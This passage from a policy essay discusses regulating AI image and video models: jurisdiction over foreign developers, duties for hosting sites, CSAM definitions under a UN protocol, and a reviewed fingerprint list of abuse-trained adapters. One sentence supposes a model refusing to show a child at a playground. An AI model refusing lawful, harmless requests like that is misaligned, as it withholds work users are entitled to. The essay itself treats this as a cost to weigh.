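Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The same could happen between countries. When Stability AI filtered Stable Diffusion 2, many users protested and kept using version 1. A national law could similarly lead people to switch to a foreign model, particularly if the law made domestic models worse at lawful work.

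An American law that applied only to American developers would not cover the four main families of video models, whose developers are Chinese (Alibaba and Tencent), British (Stability AI) and Israeli (Lightricks). Congress could extend the law to any model offered in the United States, just as the EU's ban covers any system on its market. The government would then have to enforce the law against companies that might have few staff or assets in the country.

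Hosting sites are easier for American regulators to reach because Civitai and Hugging Face are American companies. Both distribute models from abroad, so a US legal duty on hosts could affect a Chinese generator without the Chinese government's help. Some users would look for the deleted files on ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, but others might not bother, and the operator of a Chinese site has its own reasons to remove openly pornographic adapters.

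The objection that users can switch to another model is weaker for duties they hardly notice. Few people would abandon a good video model because its developer had removed known abuse images from the training data. They would have much more reason to leave if it refused to show a child at a playground.

### Who could set and enforce the categories

Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes, independent experts and international bodies define risk thresholds, and that governments enforce them. This works reasonably well for technical questions, such as how much fine-tuning a model should withstand, but is less suitable for deciding which pictures to prohibit. That decision limits what people may say and see, so legislatures should make it and courts should be able to overturn it.

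The United States and China already have a common starting point on CSAM, because both have joined a United Nations protocol that defines child pornography to include any representation of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activity. The protocol requires countries to criminalise producing and distributing such material, but it covers possession only when the material is held for purposes such as distribution or sale. Countries can cooperate against people who make or share these images even if they disagree about private possession. They would still have to agree on how the definition applies to a wholly invented child.

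A shared category for intimate images of adults would be harder to build into a model because it depends on whether the people shown consented. China also prohibits many images that an adult in the United States may lawfully make and sell. A treaty could require countries to help remove images shared without consent, but a single list of forbidden body parts would either miss abusive images or ban lawful ones.

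Agreement on open weights seems further away. Özcan and colleagues report that the declaration from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the specific risks of advanced models. Its 64 signatories did not include the United States or Britain. Licences have not made up for the lack of agreement. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models even though the licence terms forbade it.

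Payment firms can already impose rules across borders, but nobody elected them to decide which lawful pictures people may make. Police and child-protection hotlines are better placed to start with a narrow category, adapters confirmed to have been trained on CSAM. They could give hosting sites in several countries a list of these adapters' digital fingerprints, and require a second organisation to review each entry. Sites would then not need to decide what counts as abuse, and uploaders could challenge mistakes. The list would not affect private copies, and a government could try to add other material to it, so the reviewers would need the power to refuse.
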